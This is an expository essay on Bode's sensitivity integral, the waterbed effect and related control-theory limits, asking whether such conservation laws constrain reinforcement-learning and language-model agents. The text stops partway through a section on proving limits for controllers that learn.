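# When a robustness tradeoff is a conservation law for reinforcement-learning and language-model agents

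## What Bode's law says and why people apply it to AI agents

A feedback controller measures what a system is doing and uses the measurement to decide how to act on it next, as thermostats, autopilots and cruise controls do. In a 1945 book, the American engineer Hendrik Bode explained that a controller that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies has to amplify them at others. Under certain conditions, the suppression and amplification, measured on a logarithmic scale, add up to a total that no redesign of the controller can change. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pressing on one part of a waterbed makes another part bulge.

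People who train and test AI systems often fix one failure only to see another appear, a pattern that resembles Bode's law. The resemblance may point to a law that holds for every possible agent, or only to the weaknesses of current training methods. To tell which, we first need to know what Bode's result covers in control theory.

### A feedback loop and its parts

Suppose a person is showering with an unreliable boiler. When the water turns cool, they open the hot tap, but the hotter water takes about five seconds to come up the pipe. If the boiler's temperature drifts over ten minutes, the correction cancels almost all of the drift despite the delay. If the temperature rises and falls every ten seconds, the extra heat arrives half a cycle late, when the water is already warming again on its own. The person then gets larger swings than if they had left the tap alone.

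The person is the controller, the part that chooses actions based on past observations. The plant is the system the controller acts on, including the sensors and actuators that connect the two. Here it includes the tap, the pipe and the nerves in the skin. The boiler's drift is a disturbance, an outside influence that pushes the temperature away from its target. Frequency is how fast a disturbance swings, measured in radians per second (one full swing is 2π radians).

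A single curve, the sensitivity function $S$, summarises how the loop handles disturbances. At each frequency, $|S|$ is the size of the error with feedback on, divided by the size it would have with feedback off. A value of 0.1 means that feedback removes nine tenths of the disturbance, and a value of 2 means that feedback doubles it. One curve is enough because any disturbance is a sum of swings at different frequencies, and a linear loop (one where twice the push gives twice the response) handles each of them separately. The curve follows from the loop gain $L$, which describes what happens to a signal on one trip through controller and plant, both how much it grows and how late it comes back:

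$$S = \frac{1}{1+L}$$

Feedback works well where $L$ is large, because $S$ is small there. Where $L$ is close to −1, the correction arrives half a cycle late and adds to the error, as in the shower.

A common model of a motor that turns a shaft to a commanded angle shows the tradeoff. It has $L = k/(s(s+1))$, with $s = i\omega$, where $\omega$ is the frequency and $k$ is how strongly the controller reacts. With $k = 1$, a slow disturbance at 0.1 radians per second shrinks to a tenth of its size, while disturbances above about 0.7 radians per second grow, by a factor of up to 1.47. Raising $k$ to 4 shrinks the slow disturbance to a fortieth of its size but increases the worst amplification to 2.28.

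### Bode's integral

For a loop that has no unstable poles, and whose gain falls off fast enough at high frequencies (roughly, faster than $1/\omega$), Bode's result is

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(i\omega)|\,d\omega = 0$$

$S(i\omega)$ is the sensitivity at frequency $\omega$, and the integral adds up the area under the curve from the slowest disturbances to arbitrarily fast ones. The natural logarithm, ln, is negative when the loop suppresses errors and positive when it amplifies them, so halving an error counts as −0.69 and doubling it as +0.69. A loop that halves errors across a band one radian per second wide must therefore double them across another band of the same width, or enlarge them by 10% across a band about seven times as wide.

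A pole is a number $p$ that describes one of the motions the system makes before anybody closes the loop, a motion that follows $e^{pt}$ over time $t$. If the real part of $p$ is negative, the motion dies away. If it is positive, the pole is unstable and any deviation grows by itself, like the tilt of a broomstick standing on someone's palm. For loops with unstable poles $p_1, \dots, p_n$, Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, give the general form:

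$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(i\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Re}(p_i)$$

Here $\mathrm{Re}(p_i)$, the real part of each unstable pole, is the rate at which the corresponding motion grows. The total is now positive, so amplification outweighs suppression for any controller that keeps the system stable, and a faster instability increases the excess. A shorter stick has a faster unstable pole, which is why most people can balance a long broomstick but nobody can balance a pencil for long.

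The reading of these equations as conservation laws comes from Gunter Stein, a control engineer who worked at Honeywell and taught at MIT. Stein (2003), in the printed version of a 1989 lecture called *Respect the Unstable*, wrote, "I like to think of Bode's integrals as conservation laws". The conserved quantity, the integrated logarithm of sensitivity, had no name, so Stein proposed "dirt". A control designer is then a ditch digger, who can move dirt from one frequency to another but never get rid of any. Stein stated that this holds for every stabilising controller, regardless of design method, provided that the plant and controller both have finite bandwidth, meaning that neither responds to arbitrarily fast signals. However, unstable poles in the controller also count in the sum, so a badly chosen controller can add to the plant's dirt, but no controller can reduce it.

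AI agents usually act in steps, and the law has a version for that. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) derive it in a companion paper on discrete time:

$$\int_0^{2\pi} \ln|S(e^{i\omega})|\,d\omega = 2\pi \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln|p_i|$$

In discrete time, frequency is measured in radians per step, and a pole is unstable if its magnitude exceeds 1, which means that deviations multiply at each step. In the example of a magnetic levitation rig, one pole has magnitude 1.22 (deviations grow by 22% per step), which gives a total of 1.26. With no unstable poles, the total is again zero. The range of frequencies is finite because a signal can't oscillate faster than up on one step and down on the next. A designer therefore can't make the amplification negligible by spreading it over an endless range of high frequencies. This is possible in theory in continuous time, though Stein thought it unrealistic for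 physical hardware.

### Drawing an AI agent as a controller

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of some numerical reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, describes the same loop that control engineers use. The agent receives a representation of the environment's state and picks an action, and one step later it receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. A footnote explains that the book uses "agent", "environment" and "action" instead of the engineers' "controller", "plant" and "control signal" because more readers understand them. The boundary between agent and environment also matches the one between controller and plant, since the environment includes whatever the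 agent cannot change at will, even a robot's own motors and sensors.

*Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) tests three very different controllers on the same task, holding a miniature greenhouse at a target temperature. The greenhouse, which is the controlled system, or plant, was half a metre wide and had a thermometer, a fan and a 100-watt heater. Disturbances came from the room air and a living plant inside. The first controller, a conventional one, predicted the temperature a few steps ahead and picked the best heater and fan settings. The second was a reinforcement-learning policy trained for 100,000 steps on a learned model of the greenhouse, with a reward that fell as the temperature error rose. The third was GPT-4o, now an old language model, which was given the target, current and outside temperatures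 in a prompt and asked for the heater and fan settings. All three had the same target and used the same heater and fan. A claim about "every controller" has a clear meaning in this arrangement because the plant stays fixed while the controller changes freely.

Language-model agents that write code or operate a computer match the drawing less closely. A layer of software, the harness, sits between the model and its task. It assembles the model's input text, passes on its tool calls, checks the results and determines when to retry or stop. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, describe this as a loop in discrete steps. The model draws an action from a probability distribution that depends on its input text, the environment returns an observation, and the harness works that observation into the stored state for the next step. They call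 the harness the controller and the model the policy it governs. This division makes no difference to a limit on all controllers, because the harness and model together turn past observations into the next action. The pair is the controller, and the files, tools and websites it acts on are the plant. Zhang and colleagues also define a "control lag", the number of steps between when an anomaly is detected and when a correction reaches the model, which plays much the same role as the delay in the shower.

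A language model can also be the system being controlled. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes work that treats the model as a dynamical system, with an external controller that monitors and corrects its outputs. So anyone who claims that a limit applies must first say which part is the controller.

The theorem does not apply to a system just because we can draw it as a loop. The sensitivity function is defined for linear loops, and a language model choosing its next command is not a linear loop. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models inside control systems, finds that competence is rising while formal guarantees are weakening. The guarantees are weakest where a model sends commands directly to the motors, and the survey lists basic questions about robustness that researchers have barely begun to analyse.

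Some test results still make the waterbed picture tempting. *Beacon* (2025), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of a sound answer), reports a "whack-a-mole" effect after instructing each model to avoid its most common kind of error. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, this was emotional framing, in which the user's feelings sway the answer, and it made up 62.5% of the errors. With the instruction in place, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 78.67%, and a new kind of error, "tone penalty", made up 31.25% of the errors. But emotional framing also increased, from about 7.5% of all answers (62.5% of a 12% error rate) to about 14.7%. The instruction made this model worse overall, and these figures give no evidence of a fixed total of errors.

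### Four claims behind one word

People use "tradeoff" for at least four claims, and these differ a good deal in strength.

A conservation law is an equation that fixes a total for every admissible controller, so an improvement in one place requires a loss in another. Bode's integral is one example, and Emami-Naeini and de Roover also mention a simpler one, $S + T = 1$ at every frequency, where $T$ is the factor by which the loop passes both commanded values and sensor errors to the output. A controller that cancels disturbances almost perfectly at some frequency has $S$ near 0 and therefore $T$ near 1, so it passes sensor errors at that frequency to the output almost unchanged.

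A floor is a lower bound on error or loss that no admissible controller can beat. Stein's example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings and an unstable pole at about 6 radians per second. Its flexing fuselage and the sampling rate of its computers left the control loop dependable only up to about 40 radians per second, and the designers wanted good performance up to 3. The best they could do was to spread the amplification as evenly as possible over the usable band. In Zheng (2022), in *Fundamental Limits (II)*, a set of lecture slides, the smallest possible peak of $|S|$ works out as

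$$e^{(\pi p + \omega_1)/\omega_a} = e^{(6\pi + 3)/40} \approx 1.73$$

with $p$ the unstable pole, $\omega_1$ the edge of the band where performance matters and $\omega_a$ the edge of the usable band. (Stein gives the value as about 1.75.) At that level the loop could reach a phase margin, a standard measure of distance from instability, of only 35 degrees, and military specifications asked for 45. Several design teams looked for an acceptable controller and none found one. The aircraft flew because it got special relief from the specification. Bode's integral alone would not have produced this floor: it fixes the total, and the finite band then leaves no room to spread that total thin.

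A threshold is a value of some measure of uncertainty beyond which no admissible controller succeeds. Suppose a deviation $x$ grows by itself at the rate $ax$, and the actuator can push back with a strength of at most $U$. Once $x$ exceeds $U/a$, the deviation grows faster than the strongest push can reduce it, and no controller can recover. If the designer knows that gusts will never carry $x$ that far, a good controller can always recover. If the uncertainty about gusts extends past $U/a$, no controller can guarantee recovery. Stein makes the same argument for unstable systems in general and adds simulations of the X-29, in which the aircraft stays stable under a command of one size but diverges when the command is slightly larger. Below the threshold, improving one property need not worsen another, so the word "tradeoff" is misleading here.

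A frontier is the set of best combinations of two goals that a given set of methods has reached, and it may move when the methods improve. For example, in a second paper on the greenhouse, *Large Language Models for Control* (2025), Rasheed, Ravik and San ran GPT-4o on its own, with a database of past runs, and with models that predicted the effect of candidate settings. They also tried prompts that asked it to use the fan as little as possible. No version did best on both temperature error and economy. Part of the reason is physical, since the fan is the main means of cooling and a controller that avoids it has few options when the target temperature drops. But plain GPT-4o with the fan-saving prompt was nearly as accurate as the most accurate versions, which suggests that some of the others could have improved on one goal without losing on the other.

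A conservation law, a floor and a frontier can look the same on a chart of two scores, because in each case one score goes up as the other goes down. The chart shows only the controllers people have tried, but the stronger claims also cover untried ones.

### What depends on the answer

A limit that holds for every controller also holds for agents far more capable than today's, because a more capable agent is still a controller. But a proof has to establish whether "every controller" includes controllers that learn. By contrast, a frontier may not hold for more capable agents, and some frontiers move quickly. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which changes to the harness alone raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, from 69.7% to 77.0%. The lower score was therefore not a limit of the model.

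Hallucination, the confident production of false statements, may be a similar case. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) traces hallucination to the statistics of training, but attributes part of its persistence to the tests developers use to judge their models. Most of these tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, so the paper proposes changing how they are scored. If it is right, some of what looks like an unavoidable consequence of making a model useful comes from the scoring.

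Overlooking a real limit also causes problems. The X-29 teams used design software that hid the limit, and they agreed that the limit was real only late in the project, after heated arguments. A short calculation with Bode's integral at the start would have shown that the hardware or the specification had to change.

The distinction also matters for what kind of agent selection favours, where selection means any process that keeps agents that do well and drops the rest, such as training, competition between products, or evolution. If a conservation law holds across the conditions an agent will meet, an agent that pursues a single goal as hard as it can does worse under other conditions. If selection tests agents under all of them, agents that hedge by settling for moderate performance everywhere may well do better overall. The discrete-time integral gives an extreme case. For a stable plant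 that takes at least one step to respond, the average of $\ln|S|$ is zero, so, by Jensen's inequality, the average of $|S|^2$ is at least 1. When disturbances are equally strong at every frequency, no controller under the law has a smaller mean squared error than one that does nothing.

That result depends heavily on the disturbances. If only slow ones occur, the controller that concentrates on them wins easily, because its amplification falls on frequencies where nothing happens. Control engineers routinely rely on this. However, an optimiser may place the amplification at frequencies that carry no weight in its objective but matter in practice. Stein described design software that reduced sensitivity wherever the designer's chosen weights rewarded a reduction, and increased it at high frequencies that the hardware could not support. The designer discovered the problem on switching the system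 on. Stein was writing about engineers and their tools, and extending the point to agents under selection is an inference. The extension also requires a real conservation law. If the tradeoff is only a frontier, a better agent can improve under all conditions, and the tradeoff alone does not make selection favour hedging agents in the long run.

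## Finding the premises that make Bode's law hold

Bode's integral applies to every controller, but only in loops that meet certain conditions. The proof uses each condition for a specific purpose, so it shows what happens to the equation when a condition fails. It also shows that the equation alone forces a designer to give up very little. How much the designer must give up also depends on how fast a signal the hardware can handle reliably.

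### Deriving the integral

The proof treats $S$ as a function of a complex number $s = \sigma + i\omega$. So far the argument of $S$ has been $i\omega$, which stands for a steady swing at frequency $\omega$. In general a swing follows $e^{st}$, so it grows over time if $\sigma$ is positive and fades if $\sigma$ is negative. The values of $s$ with positive $\sigma$ form the right half-plane. Bode's integral runs along the edge of this half-plane, where $\sigma = 0$ and the swings are steady. The proof relies on $S$ being so smooth inside the half-plane that we can't choose its values on the edge freely.

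The smoothness comes from causality and stability. Suppose that a disturbance gives the system a brief kick at time zero, and let $h(t)$ be the loop's correction at time $t$. Then

$$S(s) = 1 + \int_0^\infty h(t)\,e^{-st}\,dt$$

where the 1 is the kick itself. The integral starts at zero because a causal controller cannot correct a kick that has not yet happened. If the closed loop is stable, $h(t)$ dies away, and in the right half-plane $e^{-st}$ shrinks as well. The integral therefore has a finite value everywhere in the right half-plane, and $S$ has a derivative at every point there. Mathematicians call such a function analytic.

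The proof needs $\ln S$ to be analytic too, and a logarithm fails where its argument is zero. Since $S = 1/(1+L)$, $S$ is zero exactly where the loop gain $L$ is infinite, which happens at the poles of the plant and controller. If none of these poles is unstable, none lies in the right half-plane, and $\ln S$ is analytic throughout. (A pole exactly on the edge, like the motor's pole at zero, does no harm, because the dip in the logarithm is too narrow to affect the area.)

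Cauchy's theorem says that an analytic function, integrated around a closed path, gives zero. Something similar holds for a hiker who returns to the starting point, whose climbs and descents must cancel. Take a path that goes up the edge from $-iR$ to $iR$ and returns along a large semicircle through the right half-plane:

$$\int_{-R}^{R} \ln S(i\omega)\,i\,d\omega + \int_{\text{arc}} \ln S(s)\,ds = 0$$

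The real part of $\ln S$ is $\ln|S|$, which is the same at $\omega$ and $-\omega$. The imaginary part, the phase, has opposite signs at $\omega$ and $-\omega$, so it cancels. The first term is therefore $2i$ times the integral of $\ln|S|$ from 0 to $R$, and the arc determines its value.

On the arc, $L$ is small, so $\ln S = -\ln(1+L) \approx -L$. The arc has length $\pi R$. If $L$ falls off like $1/s^2$, its size on the arc is proportional to $1/R^2$, and the whole contribution shrinks to zero as $R$ grows. That leaves Bode's total of zero. If $L$ falls off only like $\kappa/s$, the arc lengthens as fast as $L$ shrinks, and a fixed amount remains:

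$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(i\omega)|\,d\omega = -\frac{\pi}{2}\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \lim_{s\to\infty} sL(s)$$

Frazzoli (2011), in *Bode’s Sensitivity Integral*, a set of MIT lecture slides, sketches this argument and extends it to unstable loops. At an unstable pole $p$, $S$ is zero and $\ln S$ drops to minus infinity inside the path, so Cauchy's theorem no longer applies. The remedy is to divide out the zero. For a real pole, define

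$$\tilde S(s) = S(s)\,\frac{s+p}{s-p}$$

On the imaginary axis, $i\omega + p$ and $i\omega - p$ have the same magnitude, so $|\tilde S| = |S|$ at every frequency and the integral doesn't change. Since $\ln \tilde S$ is analytic, Cauchy's theorem applies again. On the arc, the logarithm of the new factor is about $2p/s$, which adds $\pi p$ to the total by the same calculation as for $\kappa/s$, with the opposite sign. Each unstable pole adds its own term, and complex poles come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel.

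The law covers so many controllers because, as its proof shows, the total of suppression and amplification depends on the loop gain only at its unstable poles and at extremely high frequencies. A designer who changes the gain elsewhere can move suppression and amplification to different frequencies but can't change the total.

### The total as a difference in speed

A different route needs only ordinary calculus. Chen (2023), in *Proofs of Bode’s Integral Theorem*, writes $S$ as a fraction, with one factor on top for every pole of the open loop (the system before feedback) and one factor below for every pole of the closed loop. Each pair of factors, with real poles $a$ and $b$, contributes

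$$\int_0^\infty \ln\left|\frac{i\omega - a}{i\omega - b}\right| d\omega = \frac{\pi}{2}\,(|a| - |b|)$$

For a stable pole, $|a|$ is the rate at which the corresponding motion dies away. The total is therefore the sum of the open-loop rates minus the sum of the closed-loop rates, all multiplied by $\pi/2$. Emami-Naeini and de Roover argue that this is the real meaning of the law, which the usual proofs obscure. When all the open-loop poles are stable, the total measures how much faster the system settles with feedback than without it.

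Bode's integral is zero when the gain falls off fast enough because feedback then can't change the sum of the poles. It can make one motion decay faster only by making another decay more slowly. The motor with $L = k/(s(s+1))$ has open-loop poles at 0 and −1, so its decay rates add up to 1. With feedback and $k = 1$, both motions decay at a rate of 0.5. Raising $k$ to 4 leaves both rates at 0.5 and only makes the system oscillate faster as it settles.

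If the controller also reacts to the motor's speed, feedback can make the whole system settle faster. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give the example $L = (s+1)/s^2$, which falls off like $1/s$. Both open-loop poles are at zero, so neither motion dies away by itself, but with feedback both die away at a rate of 0.5. The total is $-\pi/2$, which means more suppression than amplification, but the loop still amplifies every disturbance faster than 1 radian per second, by up to 15%. A negative total makes it possible to avoid amplification, but doesn't ensure it.

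### Removing the premises one at a time

Linearity and time-invariance come first, because without them there is no sensitivity function. Time-invariance means that the response doesn't depend on when the disturbance arrives. With linearity, it ensures that a steady oscillation in the disturbance produces an error at the same frequency, $|S|$ times as large. If either premise fails, an oscillation at one frequency may cause errors at others, or the ratio may depend on the oscillation's size. Bode's equation then has no meaning. Some tradeoff may remain, but proving one for nonlinear or learning controllers takes other methods. Many nonlinear systems are close to linear for small disturbances around a steady state, and the integral is still a good guide there.

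The condition on fall-off is easier to break in a model than in hardware. If a plant moves gradually to a new level when pushed, with $L = K/(s+1)$, then $|S|$ is below 1 at every frequency, the total is $-\pi K/2$, and a stronger controller lowers $|S|$ further at every frequency. But if $K$ is 10 and the sensor takes about a hundredth of a second to respond, the gain falls off like $1/s^2$ and the total returns to zero. The loop still reduces slow disturbances by a factor of 11, but it amplifies disturbances above about 24 radians per second by up to 7%. A pure delay $\tau$, however short, also brings the total back to zero, because the factor $e^{-s\tau}$ removes the contribution of the arc. Chen observes in *Essentials of Control Systems* that the gain of practical mechanical systems usually falls off faster than $1/s$.

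The condition is even harder to avoid for an agent that acts in steps. The loop only has to take at least one step to respond, so that a measurement cannot influence the output it measures. Fall-off at high frequencies is not required. An agent that observes, acts and then sees the result meets this condition automatically.

Without causality, the equation no longer holds. If the correction can begin before the kick, the integral for $S$ has to include negative times, where $e^{-st}$ grows without limit. $S$ then need not be analytic, so Cauchy's theorem no longer gives a total. *Performance Limitations*, a set of lecture slides on robust control (Schuster, 2025), gives an example with a plant that initially moves the wrong way when pushed. Its target jumps from 0 to 1 at time zero. A controller with advance information about the jump applies a slowly growing input beforehand that keeps the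 output at exactly 0 until the jump and at exactly 1 afterwards. This is realistic for a robot on a planned path, because its future targets are known.

A causal controller may also get advance notice of a disturbance. In the shower, a thermometer at the boiler might give the person five seconds' warning, enough to turn the tap in time. Bode's integral still holds for the feedback loop, but $|S|$ no longer gives the size of the error, because part of the correction bypasses the feedback. According to Schuster, this kind of correction is perfect only if the controller has an exact model of the plant and can invert it to find which input produces a desired output. A delay in the plant makes perfect correction impossible unless the warning comes early enough.

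### A controller that avoids the tradeoff

Some disturbances are predictable because they repeat, such as the ripple in a motor's torque. A disturbance that repeats exactly consists of oscillations at multiples of one basic frequency, called harmonics. Real machines drift a little from cycle to cycle, so a controller has to suppress a band of frequencies around each harmonic. Earlier methods could widen these bands only by amplifying other disturbances or by shifting the bands away from the harmonics.

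*Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer for Wideband Harmonic Suppression* (Muramatsu, 2024) proposed a controller without these side effects. It runs a model of the plant backwards to calculate the input that would have produced the measured output, then subtracts the input it actually sent to estimate the disturbance. A filter that stores one full cycle picks out the part of this estimate that nearly repeats, and the controller subtracts that part from its next input. The design assumes that the cycle length is known and that the plant model has no unstable poles and can be inverted without creating any.

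*The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (Muramatsu, 2026) calculates Bode's total for this controller. In one example, the harmonics are 1 radian per second apart, and the controller removes at least 30% of any disturbance within 0.25 radians per second of a harmonic, up to about 10 radians per second. The total is −157, and $|S|$ never exceeds 1 at the frequencies the digital controller can represent. The paper's subtitle describes this as avoiding the tradeoff "with time delays".

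The calculation is correct, but the total is negative because the loop gain falls off like $1/s$, not because of the delays. The total of −157 equals $-\pi\kappa/2$, the value for any stable loop with that fall-off, and Muramatsu points out that it agrees with the standard formula. Removing the one-cycle memory would leave $\kappa$, and so the total, unchanged. A delay in the whole loop would bring the total back to zero, but here an undelayed path runs alongside the delayed one. The delays determine where the suppression occurs. Below about 10 radians per second, they deepen it at the harmonics and weaken it between them. There is never amplification between the harmonics because the slow fall-off supplies enough extra suppression.

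The slow fall-off comes from inverting the plant. The response of a motor's angle to torque falls off like $1/s^2$, so for the loop gain to fall off only like $1/s$, the controller's gain has to grow with frequency. Stein's version of the law excludes this by requiring both plant and controller to have finite bandwidth. One filter in the example has its cutoff at 100 radians per second, so the design depends on the model being accurate well beyond the harmonics. A real delay in the sensor or motor would bring the total back to zero. Muramatsu's design counts the effects of such model errors as part of the disturbance, but the calculated total assumes there are none.

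Since $S + T = 1$, a controller that suppresses disturbances over a wide range of frequencies also passes sensor errors over that range. In the example, $S$ and $T$ are both near one half between roughly 10 and 100 radians per second, so the controller halves disturbances but lets half of any sensor error through.

Muramatsu also found that the negative total doesn't prevent amplification at particular frequencies. Keeping $|S|$ below 1 requires the phase of the loop gain to stay within 90 degrees of zero, because then $|1+L|$ is at least 1. In the example, the phase stays in this range because the filter's cutoff is far above the highest harmonic it suppresses. In tests with the cutoff at 1 radian per second or lower, the total was still negative, but $|S|$ repeatedly rose and fell, and amplification returned.

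The discrete-time version allows less reduction. At a thousand steps per second, the same settings give a total of −0.55 over the full range of $2\pi$, an average reduction of about 8%. Even this requires the loop to respond within the same step. If the response takes one step longer, the total is zero. Muramatsu leaves open how different ways of converting the controller to discrete time affect the result.

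The controller therefore doesn't contradict Bode's law, because it doesn't satisfy one of the law's premises. Its total matches what the general formula gives without that premise. This tradeoff may well be worthwhile for repeating disturbances in hardware with an accurate model.

### Usable bandwidth and slack

Suppose that all the premises hold, the total is zero, and a designer wants to cut disturbances to a tenth of their size at frequencies from 0 to 1 radian per second. This takes an area of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ below the axis, so amplification at other frequencies must add an equal area above it. Bode's equation doesn't limit how widely the designer may spread the amplification, so in theory they can make it as small as they like at each frequency. Spread evenly between 1 and 100 radians per second, it is just over 2%, and between 1 and 1,000 it is about 0.2%.

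Stein heard this argument from theorists who thought the integral was not really restrictive, and objected that hardware can't support such a thin layer of amplification. Amplifying by 2% across a wide range of frequencies requires the real part of the loop gain to stay close to −0.02 throughout, so the gain can't simply fade away. The hardware would need the right gain and timing at frequencies where engineers know least about its behaviour. Friction, flexing parts, sampling by the computer and limits on power all make a real loop depart from its design above some frequency. This frequency is the usable bandwidth, which Stein calls the available bandwidth. Above it, the designer can count only on the gain falling off quickly, so nearly all the suppression and amplification has to fit below it.

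The cost is now easy to calculate. Suppose that the controller holds $|S|$ at or below $\alpha$ up to a frequency $\omega_1$, that the usable bandwidth ends at $\omega_a$, and that the small area beyond it is negligible. The amplification has to fit between $\omega_1$ and $\omega_a$, and its peak is lowest when it is spread evenly:

$$\text{peak of } |S| \;\ge\; \exp\!\left(\frac{\omega_1 \ln(1/\alpha) + \pi\sum_i \mathrm{Re}(p_i)}{\omega_a - \omega_1}\right)$$

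With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\omega_1 = 1$, the smallest possible peaks are:

| Usable bandwidth (radians per second) | No unstable pole | Unstable pole at 1 radian per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 1.29 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 10 | about 230 |

In the stable case, the total is zero in every row, but the rows differ in slack, the room to put the amplification where it does little harm. A designer could ignore the law with a bandwidth of 100, but would have to give up most of the suppression with a bandwidth of 2. The unstable pole adds $\pi$ to the total, which hardly matters in the top row but multiplies the peak by 23 in the bottom row.

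A high peak also brings the loop close to instability, because $1/|S|$ is the distance between the loop gain and −1, where the loop becomes unstable. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025), a NASA paper, cites typical recommendations of 0.5 to 0.75 for this distance, which correspond to peaks of 2 to 1.33. A peak of 1.29 meets the stricter recommendation, while a peak of 1.83 meets only the looser one. At a peak of 230, an error of less than half a percent in the loop gain could make the system unstable.

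Stein used the same reasoning to explain why people can't balance short sticks. A stick of length $\ell$ with its mass at the end has an unstable pole at $\sqrt{g/\ell}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Stein estimated that people can control such a stick reliably up to about 10 to 15 radians per second. With a limit of 12.5 radians per second, even someone who spread the amplification perfectly would have a peak amplification of at least 2.2 with a one-metre stick, 4.2 with a 30-centimetre stick and 7.6 with a 15-centimetre pencil. Stein's rule of thumb for aircraft is that the usable bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole.

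Estimating the usable bandwidth can be difficult. Grauer checked Stein's figure of 40 radians per second for the X-29 against NASA documents and detailed models of the aircraft. The fuselage first flexed at about 70 radians per second, and the sampling rate was too fast to be the limit. Grauer confirmed Stein's general conclusion but not the source of the 40. Using 70 instead of 40 lowers the smallest possible peak for the X-29 from 1.73 to 1.37.

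Grauer's models also show how far a real controller's peak can be above the smallest possible value. In fast, low-altitude flight, the X-29's main digital controller had a peak of 2.7 and its simpler analogue backup had a peak of 2.0. Their unstable poles were almost the same, at 5.1 and 5.2 radians per second, and Stein's formula with a bandwidth of 40 gives a minimum peak of about 1.6 for both. The law therefore doesn't explain why their peaks differed. The digital controller's higher peak may have allowed stronger suppression of slow disturbances, or its design may have had room for improvement.

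The usable bandwidth can also shrink while the system is running. An actuator with a limited speed can follow fast swings only if they are small, because the frequency of the swing times its size must stay below that limit. If it can follow a swing of a given size up to 10 radians per second, it can follow one five times larger only up to 2. As a rough guide, a controller designed for the 10-radian row of the table then has to work in the 2-radian row. Stein pointed to the Saab Gripen, an unstable aircraft that crashed while landing on an early test flight in 1989. Media reports blamed control software that became unstable when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed. According to Stein, a redesign that assumed a lower bandwidth could help, but by Bode's integral it would also suppress disturbances less well.

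Some plants limit the slack even with perfect hardware. A zero in the right half-plane is a number $z$ for which an input growing like $e^{zt}$ has no lasting effect on the measured output. For a plant with one such zero, Schuster gives a second integral:

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(i\omega)|\,\frac{2z}{z^2+\omega^2}\,d\omega = \pi \ln \prod_i \left|\frac{p_i+z}{p_i-z}\right|$$

The weight $2z/(z^2+\omega^2)$ is small at frequencies well above $z$, so amplification there adds little to the total. The designer therefore has to put most of the amplification below about $z$, however fast the hardware is. If an unstable pole lies close to $z$, the right-hand side is very large. In Schuster's example, a controller balances a rod that has a tenth of the mass of the hand holding it, but measures only the hand's position. Some disturbance grows at least 42-fold under any linear controller that keeps the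 rod upright. Measuring the far end of the rod instead removes the zero and therefore this limit.

### Questions for any claimed law

Anyone who claims a conservation law for AI agents should say which premises it needs and whether the agents meet them. An agent that reads about a problem before it occurs has advance notice, and one that learns during a task isn't time-invariant. They should also say which quantity adds up to a fixed total, and what that total is. Muramatsu's controller and the simple loop $K/(s+1)$ both obey an exact equation, yet neither has to amplify anything in the range its model covers. Finally, they should say how much slack there is, which in control depends on the usable bandwidth. For an agent that writes code or answers questions, we first have to find out what takes the place of frequency. Until then, even a proven total would not tell us whether improving the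 agent in one place makes it 2% worse elsewhere or makes it useless.

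## Proving a limit for every controller, including those that learn

A controller that learns during the task falls outside Bode's integral, and learning sometimes removes a limit that holds for every fixed linear controller. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, analyses a very small example:

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w_t$$

The deviation $x_t$ starts at zero, $u_t$ is the controller's action, and $w_t$ is a disturbance between −1 and 1. The factor $a$ is constant, but suppose the controller knows only that it lies between −3 and 3. If the controller always applies $u_t = -kx_t$, each step multiplies the deviation by $a - k$, so the deviation stays bounded only if $a - k$ lies between −1 and 1. No single $k$ works for every $a$ from −3 to 3.

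A controller that learns can do better. Ho's controller tracks which values of $a$ fit the observations so far, and acts as if $a$ were the midpoint of that range. At first the midpoint is 0, so the controller does nothing, and the disturbance may push the deviation to 1. If the next deviation is 3, then $a$ must lie between 2 and 3. The controller then uses 2.5, which keeps the following deviation to at most $0.5 \times 3 + 1 = 2.5$. Ho proves that the deviation never exceeds 4, whatever $a$ and the disturbances are.

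No other causal controller can guarantee less than 4. An adversary can choose $a$ and the disturbances to do as much harm as possible. The first disturbance pushes the deviation to a size of at least 1, and this step reveals nothing about $a$, because the deviation started at zero. The adversary then sets $a$ to 3 or −3 and the next disturbance to 1 or −1, so that both push in the same direction as the controller's action. The new deviation has a size of at least $3 + 1 = 4$. Randomising doesn't help, because the average size over the adversary's two options is at least 4 for any action. If $a$ lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, the best possible guarantee is $1 + \Delta$. A controller that knew $a$ could guarantee 1, so not knowing $a$ adds exactly $\Delta$ to the best guarantee.

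Learning helps here only because $a$ stays the same. If $a$ can change at every step, the adversary can use the same strategy again each time, and for $\Delta \ge 1$ no controller can keep the deviation bounded.

### What the proof can use

A proof about every controller can use only what all controllers have in common. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, a survey by the control theorist Lei Guo, defines a feedback law as any sequence of functions

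$$u_t = h_t(y_0, y_1, \dots, y_t)$$

where $y_0, \dots, y_t$ are the observations up to time $t$. The functions can be as complicated as we like and can differ from one step to the next. A neural network that keeps training while it acts fits this definition, because its weights at time $t$ depend on its initial weights and on what it has observed since. The proof therefore can't assume that the controller is linear, has a limited memory or uses a particular learning algorithm. Causality is often the only property left.

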